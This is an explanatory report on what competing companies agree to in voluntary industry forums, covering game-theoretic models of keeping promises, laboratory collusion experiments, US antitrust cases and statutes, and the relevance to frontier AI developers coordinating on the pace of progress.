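# What voluntary industry forums can agree on, and how terms on price and cost fare

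## What industry forums are and what kinds of promise they make

An industry forum is a body in which competing companies meet to write rules for themselves or share information, without being legally required to. Examples include trade associations, standards committees and safety groups. Companies have used these forums to agree on the sizes of plugs and bolts, the minimum quality of goods that buyers cannot easily inspect, and the warnings that television stations show before violent programs. They have seldom used them to agree openly on how much each company will charge, spend or produce.

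That pattern is a hypothesis. Secret cartels show that rivals can agree on prices, and a technical rule that everyone accepts may change very little. Testing it requires careful wording, because everyday terms cover several types of forum and several types of promise.

### Types of forum

A trade association represents the companies of one industry. Its usual work includes lobbying government, dealing with the media, collecting statistics, giving legal and accounting advice, and issuing codes of practice, according to *Trade associations, professions and self-regulating bodies* (2004) by the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority. An American example is the Direct Marketing Association, whose members sold by mail and telephone. In a 1998 speech, *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the association's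 proposal that members stop soliciting anyone who had joined a do-not-contact list.

A standards body has a narrower job, writing technical specifications that companies may adopt or ignore. One example is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which Pitofsky counted among the groups that issue tens of thousands of voluntary standards to promote safety or quality.

A self-regulatory body backed by statute is a borderline case of an industry forum, because part of its authority comes from legislation. The Office of Fair Trading gave the example of the bodies concerned with investment business under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The act had its own arrangements for checking whether their rules harmed competition, so the general prohibition on anticompetitive agreements did not apply to them.

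Self-regulators can put pressure on companies even without a statute behind them. The National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up in 1971, hears complaints about misleading advertisements, and compliance with its decisions is voluntary. Pitofsky reported that by 1998 the system had handled more than 3,500 cases, and that in the clear majority the advertiser had changed or dropped the advertisement. If an advertiser refused, its case was often referred to the FTC, which may partly explain why so many complied.

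The Office of Fair Trading acknowledged that the boundaries between such bodies "may be indistinct". What a body is called matters little under competition law, because the authority looks at whether the body's rules appreciably restrict competition.

### Types of promise

The promises that members exchange differ in how much they leave each company to decide alone.

| Kind of promise | What it settles | Example |
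|---|---|---|
| Technical code | How members design, test, monitor or document a product or process, while each finds its own way of paying for it | Every new car carries an exhaust filter |
| Information sharing | Which facts members pass to one another or to a collector | Each member reports last year's sales, and the association publishes the total |
| Audit and disclosure | Who may inspect a member, and what the member must reveal | Each member tells customers whether it sells its mailing list |
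| Cost term | How much a member must or may spend on something, or which costs it must bear | No car maker spends more than a set sum on a filter |
| Price term | A price that members charge or pay | Optometrists refuse a vision plan's patients until the plan pays more |
| Output or pace term | How much, how fast or how capable a product members make or release | Oil importers stop selling lubricants in Puerto Rico |

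The optometrist and oil importer examples are real cases from the FTC's guide to price fixing. The importers limited output to try to get the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee on lubricants.

The two filter rules in the table look similar but work quite differently. Suppose one car maker can fit a filter for $120 and another for $200 (invented figures). A rule that every car needs a filter raises both companies' costs, and probably their prices. It is still a technical code, because each maker picks its own design, looks for a cheaper one and decides how much of the expense to pass on. The maker with the $200 filter also has a reason to improve, since matching its rival's cost would save it $80 per car.

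A promise by the makers to spend no more than $150 on a filter would be a cost term. Makers could not compete by spending more on better filters, and a buyer willing to pay extra for a cleaner car could not get one. A promise to spend at least $150 would also be a cost term, since it would take away an efficient maker's reward for building a good filter cheaply.

European competition guidelines make a similar distinction. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, one condition for safely agreeing on a joint sustainability standard is that participants stay free to adopt higher standards. Unlike the spending cap, the filter requirement leaves them that freedom.

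Other cases are harder to classify. Charles Rule (1989), in *Business Self-Regulation*, a speech given as head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that legitimate self-regulation first affects a product's quality and cost, not its price or quantity. But a change in cost soon changes the price. Every technical code also limits output slightly because, according to a Supreme Court observation that Pitofsky quoted, an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products.

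Some rules are also worded as technical or ethical standards but have a commercial effect. The FTC's guide to agreements that need case-by-case study describes an organization of store planners whose mandatory code of ethics discouraged members from offering free or discounted design work. According to Pitofsky, a National Association of Broadcasters code barred advertisers from promoting more than one product in a 30-second commercial. This format rule obliged advertisers with several products to buy more airtime. Anyone who counts how often forums agree on price has to decide how to classify such rules, and will find too few price terms if they go by the wording alone.

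### Why companies join

The plainest reason companies comply with a standard is interoperability. A manufacturer whose plug meets the standard can sell to everyone whose socket meets it, so each company gains by complying once its rivals do, and little policing is necessary. Rule added that common standards help small companies enter a market, because they don't have to build a whole network of compatible products themselves.

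Shared reputation works less smoothly. Buyers often cannot judge quality before they are harmed; Rule's examples were salmonella poisoning and the crash of a commuter airliner. A minimum standard reassures buyers and can raise demand for every member's product. But a member can become a free rider, saving money by skimping on safety while benefiting from the reputation that the other members' restraint protects. Pitofsky noted that professional associations respond by disciplining members and rejecting unqualified applicants.

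Fear of regulation is another motive. Pitofsky described FTC staff working with industry groups on self-regulation so that government rules would become unnecessary, and companies have an interest in writing the rules themselves. This motive lasts only as long as the threat of regulation, and it invites free riding, because if the forum prevents a statute, companies that stayed outside the forum escape it too.

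These are two enforcement officials' accounts of why companies cooperate, and neither man measured companies' motives. Both also knew of less public-spirited reasons. Rule recalled that makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wiring in buildings, secured a provision in a national electrical code that disqualified plastic conduit. The provision was technical, but it was worth a good deal of money to the companies that asked for it, so technical codes may not be the easy, neutral part of a forum's work.

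### Antitrust law in outline

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, expects each company to set its prices and other terms alone. A seller that charges too much then loses customers to a rival, and an agreement between the two removes that check. US courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their purpose or effect. The reason, according to the FTC's overview of dealings between competitors, is that courts long ago judged these practices inherently harmful to consumers. A defendant may argue that no agreement existed but, according to a Department of Justice primer, not that the prices were reasonable or that the companies needed the agreement to avoid ruinous competition. The FTC regards a limit on production or sales as "just as illegal as direct price fixing", because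 a smaller supply drives up the price. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offense.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Technical codes usually fall under this rule, and Rule called his department's attitude to them "cautious tolerance", though the per se rule would still apply to any code that was a sham covering a price agreement. Companies can also get into trouble without promising anything, by sharing competitively sensitive information, which means facts such as prices, costs, customers and release plans that would help rivals predict one another's conduct. The FTC's list of topics that may draw scrutiny includes costs, capacity, production quotas and research plans. Old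 figures that a third party has collected and combined are much safer to share. The FTC's guide to trade associations cites a "safety zone" for data more than three months old, from at least five participants, none of which accounts for more than 25% of the statistic. An industry of four companies could never have qualified, and the US agencies withdrew the health-care policy statements behind that test in 2023.

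### The claim and its two explanations

This report tests the claim that companies in voluntary forums readily agree on technical codes and many forms of information sharing and audit, but seldom on terms for price, cost, output or pace. There are two competing explanations.

The legal explanation is that companies would make such promises if antitrust law did not stop them. The penalties are heavy, and a voluntary promise can still break the law. The Office of Fair Trading thought any recommendation on prices was likely to affect competition appreciably, and it treated a recommendation as a decision of the association even if members were free to ignore it. The law may also deter promises that it allows. A company in doubt can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a proposed joint activity, but there is less general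 guidance. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. That work was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until it is finished, a cautious lawyer has good reason to keep costs off the agenda.

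According to the incentive explanation, promises on price and spending would fail even if they were lawful. Companies have different costs, so a price or spending figure that suits one hurts another, and they may never agree. If they do, each company gains most by secretly breaking its promise while its rivals keep theirs. A secret discount is much harder for rivals to detect than a missing filter, which they can check for by buying the car.

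The explanations lead to different predictions where a government grants an antitrust exemption, which is a statute that takes a defined kind of agreement out of antitrust law. If the law is the obstacle, price and cost terms should appear and last wherever there is an exemption, whereas if incentives are, an exemption should produce few agreements, or agreements that members soon break.

Two things make this test less reliable. First, illegality itself weakens the incentive to keep an agreement. Under the British rules that the Office of Fair Trading described, an agreement that appreciably restricts competition is void unless it meets the conditions for an exception, so members cannot rely on a court to enforce it. When an illegal cartel collapses because its members cheat, the law is partly responsible, and the collapse is poor evidence that a lawful agreement would also have failed. Second,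 companies often make price agreements in private, as the FTC points out, while they publish their technical codes. The absence of price terms from the public record is therefore weak evidence that rivals never agreed on any.

The question has become pressing because of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on these companies to coordinate limits on the rate of AI progress and acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

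## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It makes the incentive explanation more exact by separating promises that companies will keep without supervision from promises that each would gain by breaking. Which kind a promise is depends on the payoffs, meaning what each company gains or loses under each combination of choices. The payoffs in the next two subsections are invented.

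### Three games

Two phone makers are choosing between a round charging connector and a flat one. If they choose the same connector, their customers can share chargers and each maker gains 5. If they choose differently, neither gains anything. Economists call this a pure coordination game. Once the makers agree on the round connector, one that switched alone would drop from 5 to 0, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. They would gain just as much from agreeing on the flat connector, and a single meeting could be enough to choose one.

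Agreement is harder to reach if each maker has already built a factory for its own design. Say the round connector is now worth 6 to the first maker and 3 to the second, the flat one is worth 3 to the first and 6 to the second, and a mismatch still gives both nothing. Whichever connector they choose, the agreement will last, since the maker that wanted the other one still prefers 3 to 0. But each has a reason to hold out for its own design, which helps explain why standards committees can be slow. The maker that gets its design could pay the other 1.5, leaving both with 4.5, but then they would also have to agree on the payment.

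Suppose three firms make a product whose accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry. Each firm can spend 6 on safety, and each firm that does so creates a benefit of 4 for every firm, including itself. A firm's payoff depends on how many of its rivals spend.

| Rivals that spend | Payoff if the firm spends | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |

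A firm always gains 2 by keeping its money, because it saves 6 and loses only 4. All three therefore end up with 0, although each would have had 6 if all had spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who then both serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

Promising to spend doesn't change the numbers in the table. According to *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), theorists agree that non-binding talk helps in coordination games but disagree about whether it helps in dilemmas.

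Technical codes can belong to any of these games. A plug standard is a coordination game. A rule that every car needs an exhaust filter is a dilemma if buyers won't pay extra for cleaner air, since each maker would rather leave the filter out while its rivals fit theirs. So the theory predicts that forums will have trouble with any code that costs members money without helping them sell, even a technical one.

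### When a costly promise can last

Companies usually deal with one another for years, so they can punish cheating. In the safety example, suppose the three firms promise to spend in every period, and that if one of them fails to, the others stop spending for good. A firm thinking of cheating must weigh the gain in one period against the losses in all later ones.

The firm weighs them using its discount factor, d, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A patient firm has a d close to 1. Keeping the promise brings 6 in every period, which is worth 6/(1 − d) today. Cheating brings 8 once and 0 afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good if 6/(1 − d) ≥ 8, so d must be at least 0.25. Dividing the immediate gain from cheating (8 − 6) by the difference between the cheating and punishment payoffs (8 − 0) gives the same figure.

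This condition is easy to meet. If a period is a year, a firm only needs to value next year's profit a quarter as much as this year's. Two changes make the condition much harder to meet.

The first is slow detection. If rivals take two periods to notice, the cheat collects 8 twice and the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.25, so d must be at least 0.5. If they take four, d must be at least about 0.71.

The second is unequal cost. Suppose one firm must spend 9 to achieve what the others do for 6. The deal now leaves it with 12 − 9 = 3, while cheating still brings 8, so it needs a discount factor of at least (8 − 3)/(8 − 0) = 0.625. With a two-period delay in detection as well, it needs at least 0.79. If all three firms have a discount factor of 0.5 and detection is immediate, the two lower-cost firms would keep the deal and the higher-cost firm would break it.

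The cheaper firms could save the deal by each paying the expensive firm 1 after checking that it had spent the money. All three would then get 5, and each would need a discount factor of only 0.375. But the firms would have to know one another's costs, which are competitively sensitive information, and the expensive firm would have an incentive to exaggerate its own. The cheaper firms could also go ahead without the expensive one. Each would then get 2 instead of 6 and need a discount factor of 0.5, while the expensive firm would free-ride and get 8.

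So a promise lasts longest if rivals can quickly see whether a member has kept it and if keeping it costs members similar amounts. A rule about a visible product feature often meets the first condition, while a promise to spend a given sum often meets neither.

Patience makes the deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. However patient the firms are, spending nothing is also stable, because no firm wants to be the only one that spends. Repetition therefore turns the dilemma partly into a coordination problem, in which firms need a way to move together to the better outcome. This is one reason to expect non-binding talk to matter.

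### Cheating in secret

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, applied similar reasoning to price. He assumed that the few sellers in an industry would like to collude, and asked why they often can't. He argued that a cartel has to police its members, and that policing is a problem of information. A member that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, but only until its rivals find out and match the cut. The gain from cheating therefore depends on how quickly they find out.

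Rivals seldom see the price a customer actually paid, and a seller can disguise a price cut as some other favor to the buyer. Rivals do see when a customer leaves, but customers also leave for reasons other than a secret price cut. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the cartel member to a gambler who has lost more often than the odds suggest and must decide whether the die is loaded.

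Stigler showed that a secret discount is harder to hide when more buyers receive it. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller that gives it to 100 customers runs a 63% risk of discovery, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. He therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price with many small buyers but to give discounts to a few large ones. He also expected collusion to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, and badly in construction, where the important buyers keep changing. Having more sellers also makes cheating more rewarding, because a cheat can take a few customers from each rival without arousing suspicion.

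Cartels also have stronger methods of policing their members, such as fixing each member's share of the market or assigning every buyer to one seller, so that members gain little from offering discounts. Stigler pointed out that these methods are also the easiest for antitrust authorities to detect. The law therefore makes a cartel's best enforcement methods too risky to use, in addition to denying it the help of the courts. Stigler also warned that accounts of collapsed cartels are a biased sample, since successful ones are less likely to be discovered.

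A promise to spend money on safety is at least as hard to police as an agreed price. Customers know what they paid, but a safety budget is visible only inside the company, which can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Opening the books helps only partly. Some cartels inspected their members' accounts, and Stigler thought that even this gave only limited assurance.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model AI development and find that hidden progress causes the same difficulty. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to raise their capabilities. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady but slower rate. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

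The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model represents as an effective hazard. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep to the safe pace. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by departing from it. Between these boundaries, always racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable. In one of the paper's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

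In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If each firm can also hide its new models for a fixed time before release, pacing lasts in this range only when the delay is short enough. The penalty for being caught is weaker than in the safety example because the cheating firm keeps the lead it built in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay. Above the upper boundary, the firms' own fear of disaster sustains pacing however long the delay.

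These results assume two evenly matched firms that know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one that thinks it is small may believe it falls in the range where only racing makes sense.

### Agreements to do less

In the safety example, an agreement that holds raises each firm's spending from nothing to 6. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, built a model in which a similar agreement lowers spending instead. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each first chooses how much to invest in sustainability, for instance by giving chickens better living conditions. The investment raises the price buyers will pay for that firm's product. After seeing each other's investment, the firms choose how much to produce.

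The price of the first firm's product is a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂, where v₁ is its level of sustainability, q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and γ measures how easily buyers substitute one product for the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Sustainability costs the firm rv₁²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The table applies the paper's formulas to one case, in which γ is 0.5, r is 2, and a exceeds the cost of producing one unit by 100.

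| What the firms agree on | Sustainability of each | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 |

Firms allowed to agree on sustainability choose less of it than firms allowed no agreements at all. Under competition, each firm invests partly to win customers from the other. When they decide together, they take into account that one firm's gain is the other's loss, so they invest less. An agreement on output leads to more sustainability, because each sale brings more profit and the firms can no longer compete for customers by selling as much as they like. This ranking holds throughout the basic model, and it also holds if the firms compete on price, provided that investment is costly enough.

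As the profit column shows, an agreement on output alone adds little to profits in this case, because the firms spend almost all of the gain trying to outdo each other. They gain more by agreeing on sustainability alone, which competition authorities are also more willing to allow. Buyers lose under all three agreements here. They can gain from an output agreement, but only if the products are closer substitutes and investment is cheap.

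Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, cite European cases that fit the pessimistic prediction, including one in which truck makers colluded to delay cleaner engines. Schinkel and Treuren, in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement*, found that when firms agree directly on the level of responsibility, they put in less effort, even if they care about it for its own sake.

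Whether the result applies to safety depends mainly on whether one firm's investment hurts or helps its rivals. In the basic model it hurts them by taking their customers, but in the safety example it helps them. Schinkel and Spiegel also considered investment that helps rivals, by letting one firm's investment raise demand for the other's product. This might happen if buyers heard that the industry was improving but weren't sure which firm was responsible. The result reverses once this spillover exceeds γ/2. In the case above, an agreement on sustainability raises investment if each firm's effort adds more than a quarter as much to demand for its rival's product as to demand for its own.

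A safety feature that helps sell the product, such as better crash protection in a car, probably falls on the pessimistic side, and a joint standard could give firms an excuse to stop improving it. Measures to prevent an accident that would discredit or close down the whole industry are more like the safety example. Many measures do both, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger in a given industry. The model also leaves out people who are not customers, so its firms would spend nothing to protect bystanders, with or without an agreement.

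The model also makes the firms' task easier by assuming that they are identical, that there are no outsiders, and that they can write their agreement into a contract. Schinkel and Spiegel found that without a contract, an agreement on investment is not self-enforcing when firms choose their investment only once, because if one firm cheats, the other has no later investment decision with which to retaliate. The same problem would affect a promise about any single, irreversible safety decision.

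### What happens when people can talk

Experiments can show how the same group behaves with and without conversation, which is hard to observe in real industries. Fonseca and Normann put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each student repeatedly set a price between 0 and 100. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price served all 300 simulated buyers, or shared them if firms tied. Most groups played 29 periods in silence, then 24 periods in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing their prices. There were six groups of each size.

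| Firms in the market | Discount factor needed to collude | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Collusion among n firms requires a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n, by the same calculation as in the safety example, because a firm that cheats takes the whole market instead of one share of it. From the 21st period on, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each period, which serves as a discount factor of about 0.83. In theory, groups of up to six could therefore collude and groups of eight could not, whether or not they talked. In the experiment, only the pairs had much success without talking, while even the groups of eight kept the average price at 55 when they could talk. Talk raised prices in all 24 markets, and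 the gain was largest with four firms.

Messages helped the students choose a price and repair the agreement after someone broke it. More than half the groups settled on 100 in the first period in which they could talk. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 episodes in which a student undercut an agreed price of 100 by one. In eight of them, the others responded patiently and kept the price from falling further. But one group of eight students, after holding the price at 100 for 12 periods, forgave cheating three periods in a row. The agreement collapsed when some members retaliated, and the price averaged 38 from then on.

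This is quite different from the automatic, permanent punishment in the worked example. Real cartels also behave differently from what theory predicts. Bernheim and Madsen (2014) observed in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* that standard models explain neither why members deliberately cheat nor why the others often tolerate it.

The effects of talk also lasted after it ended. Six further groups of four talked first and then played in silence. Their average price was 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for the four-firm groups that had not yet talked. Prices in groups that never talked stayed near the bottom throughout, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. If companies behave similarly, ending a cartel's meetings will not immediately restore competition.

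The effect on prices also depends on what participants discuss. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) distinguished hard information (verifiable facts about past conduct) from soft information (unverifiable statements about future conduct). Prices rose substantially when participants shared soft information, but only slightly when they shared hard information. This gives some support to the legal preference for old, verified statistics over discussion of plans.

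Gomez Martinez and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the work of an industry forum, because their subjects could agree on which product to sell but not on its price. Two firms each offered a buyer a "fair" product, which cost 15 to make, or an "unfair" one, which cost nothing to make but took 70 from a third participant if the buyer chose it. In one treatment, the firms could first negotiate over which products to offer. The experiment had three versions with 368 participants in total, including 136 students in the main version.

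The chance to agree made almost no difference to how often the fair product was sold, which was 65.4% of the time without negotiation and 63.7% with it. It did make the firms' choices more alike. Both firms offered the fair product in 54.6% of markets, up from 43.5%, and both offered the unfair one in 22.2%, up from 13.0%. How much participants cared about the third party seemed to matter more than whether they could agree. On this evidence, letting firms write a joint standard makes their choices more uniform, but the standard may be a bad one.

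Neither experiment reproduces the conditions that make promises hardest to keep. Fonseca and Normann's students all had the same costs, so no one carried a heavier burden than the rest, and they saw every price at the end of each period, so nobody could cheat in secret. They earned about £14 each for an hour's work and faced no fines or prison sentences, so their willingness to discuss prices is weak evidence of how far the law deters executives from discussing them. Each firm was also a single student, whereas an executive who promises a price or a safety budget depends on sales staff and engineers to carry it out. Stigler remarked that a suspected price-cutter may simply blame a disobedient subordinate.

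## What courts and competition authorities have allowed and forbidden

If antitrust law keeps price and cost off a forum's agenda, it matters exactly which terms the law forbids. Decided cases are the best guide, but they are a skewed sample because judges never see codes that nobody objects to or secret agreements that nobody discovers. The cases below show where a company's lawyer should expect trouble, but they are little help in judging how often forums make agreements of any kind.

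### A bidding ban defended as a safety measure

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures for a fee. Its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another. The ban covered any figure that would let a client compare engineers on price before choosing one, even an estimate of the days of work required. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation, then discuss the fee. If they could not agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

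The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the facts but argued that bidding was dangerous. An economical design takes extensive testing and calculation, so an engineer who won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on that work, and the client might get a wasteful or even unsafe structure. The argument had some merit, because engineering fees were only about 5% of construction costs. On a $10 million project, a 20% discount on the fee would save the client $100,000, but a design that made construction 2% more expensive would add $200,000.

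The trial court held that the ban was illegal on its face, without deciding whether bidding led to worse engineering. The society argued on appeal that the court should have considered the evidence on safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978.

The Court began by explaining that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition, not every reasonable argument. Congress decides whether competition is good for a particular industry, and it has exempted some activities, such as farm cooperatives and insurance.

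The society had not fixed any fees, but its ban stopped every client, however experienced, from comparing prices. Its defense weakened its case further, because the ban could improve safety only if it kept fees higher than bidding would have. The society was in effect asking the Court to approve higher fees.

The Court accepted that a client might reasonably care more about quality than price, and that an engineer might refuse to name a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society preferred. But the society had imposed its view on the whole market instead of letting each buyer and seller decide. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if their makers are careless, so exempting such goods would have amounted to repealing the statute.

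The society could still propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the outcome, wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rule. He thought the society's existing rule was far too broad in any case, since it stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if they all had complete information about the project.

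Readers disagree about how much the decision rules out. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in the society's own magazine, treats it as an application of the per se rule. But the Court rejected the safety defense under the more lenient rule of reason, which is more worrying for a forum with good intentions. Pitofsky read the case more narrowly, suggesting that the justices did not believe a bidding ban was the best way to make buildings safe. He thought that refusing ever to consider benefits such as safety would go too far. The society's own conduct gave some reason to doubt that the ban was needed for safety. Until 1968 it had let members bid for work abroad where local practice required it, and from 1972 it allowed price quotations for research and development projects.

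The courts have kept to the principle, though Pitofsky's reading may describe how enforcers choose their cases. According to the society's magazine, the Supreme Court applied the principle again in 2021, when it ruled against limits on education-related payments to college athletes and told anyone who wanted an exception to ask Congress. An agreement to spend at least a set sum on safety could face the same objection, because the usual argument for such an agreement is that competition makes companies spend too little on safety.

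### A safety standard captured by one side

The dispute over steel conduit that Rule recalled did not involve prices or budgets. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include manufacturers, unions, insurers and firefighters, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and insurers and electrical inspectors rely on it. The code approved steel conduit, and Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, asked the association to approve plastic as well. Despite some concern that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, a professional panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

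Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a summary for law students. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because it found that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

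Indian Head sued, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion. US courts triple private antitrust damages, so the final bill would be $11.4 million.

Allied Tube relied on the immunity that US law gives companies when they lobby the government for rules that would hurt their rivals. It argued that so many governments copied the code that influencing the association was a way of influencing legislation. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because a private association is not a legislature, especially if some of its members would profit from excluding a competitor. Allied Tube had fully complied with the association's rules, but this did not help it. Standards benefit competition only if the process has safeguards against members who would gain from a biased result, and these rules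 lacked them.

The case fits poorly with the claim that companies readily agree on technical codes. The members split almost evenly over which material to allow, and the two sides then spent years in court.

### Carmakers and the timing of pollution controls

The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to clean exhaust fumes, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using that cooperation to slow the work down. Its suit named General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, and alleged delays since 1953. The companies had been sharing patents on the devices under a 1955 agreement, and the department claimed that they had stopped competing to develop and install the devices and to buy patents from outsiders.

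If the allegation was true, the carmakers used a technical forum to agree on how quickly to introduce the technology. Such an agreement would have appealed to them because a carmaker that fitted a device early would have added to its own costs and shown regulators that the technology worked, making it harder for the others to ask for more time.

No court decided whether the companies had done this. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled after eight months of negotiation. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, records that the companies would not accept any settlement that included an admission of liability. Several states and local governments wanted an admission because it would have helped them sue for triple damages. The court refused to let them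 join the case and approved the settlement in October 1969.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The version in the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the companies from conspiring to limit the development or installation of pollution controls. They could not agree to delay installation or otherwise restrict one another's decisions about when to install a device. They could still do joint research if the agreement was otherwise lawful. They also had to license their older shared patents to anyone free of charge.

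The original decree was stricter in some respects. It also prohibited the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The 1982 version allowed joint statements to regulators, as long as the companies did not promise one another to withhold their individual views.

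Because the allegation was settled, it is weak evidence of what the carmakers did, though better evidence of the government's position. Over 13 years the authorities became more relaxed about shared research and joint lobbying, but they kept the ban on agreements to delay.

### What Congress has protected

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* limits the antitrust risk for companies that cooperate on technical work. It began as a 1984 law on research alone and now covers joint ventures for research, testing, building prototypes, exchanging research information and, under certain conditions, production. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, normally within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and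 legal costs, instead of triple damages.

The act does not cover exchanges of information "relating to costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing, or distribution" unless the venture reasonably requires them. It also does not cover agreements to divide a market or to restrict what members produce outside the venture. Agreements that restrict members' other research are covered only where the venture needs them to protect its confidential information. So rivals could use the act to develop a safer product together, but it would not cover a promise to slow down the research that each does separately.

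Ordinary antitrust law applies to activities the act excludes, so exclusion alone does not make an activity illegal. Members of a joint project may also exchange cost data and keep the act's protection if the project cannot work without that data.

The *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* gave similar benefits to bodies that write voluntary standards, including for their policies on intellectual property, which affect the royalties that patent holders can charge. To qualify, a body must have an open process, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. One principle Congress listed was that no single group should dominate the work, as one did at the fire association's meeting. The act has the same exclusion for information on cost and price, unless the work reasonably requires it, but it excludes agreements that "set or restrain prices" without that exception.

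The act protects only the standards body itself, and the companies that take part have the same liability as before. If a court held a body that had given notice of its work responsible for a loss like Indian Head's, the body would owe $3.8 million plus interest and costs, while a company that had packed the vote would still face $11.4 million. Congress reasoned that standards bodies gain nothing from antitrust violations and have little money for lawsuits. It also judged that they were unlikely to lose such lawsuits in most cases, so the act relieved them of a small risk.

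Another part of the same law raised the maximum penalties for price fixing from three years in prison and a $10 million corporate fine to their present level. Congress made technical cooperation safer while making price agreements riskier, which would push a cautious forum toward the pattern this report is testing.

### Sharing information about cyberattacks

A company that detects a cyberattack can help its rivals by describing it to them, but lawyers worried that regular contact of this kind might look like collusion. To reassure them, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement in April 2014 saying that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings. The statement dealt with technical material, such as the signature of a malicious program or a defense against it, which doesn't reveal what a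 company plans to charge.

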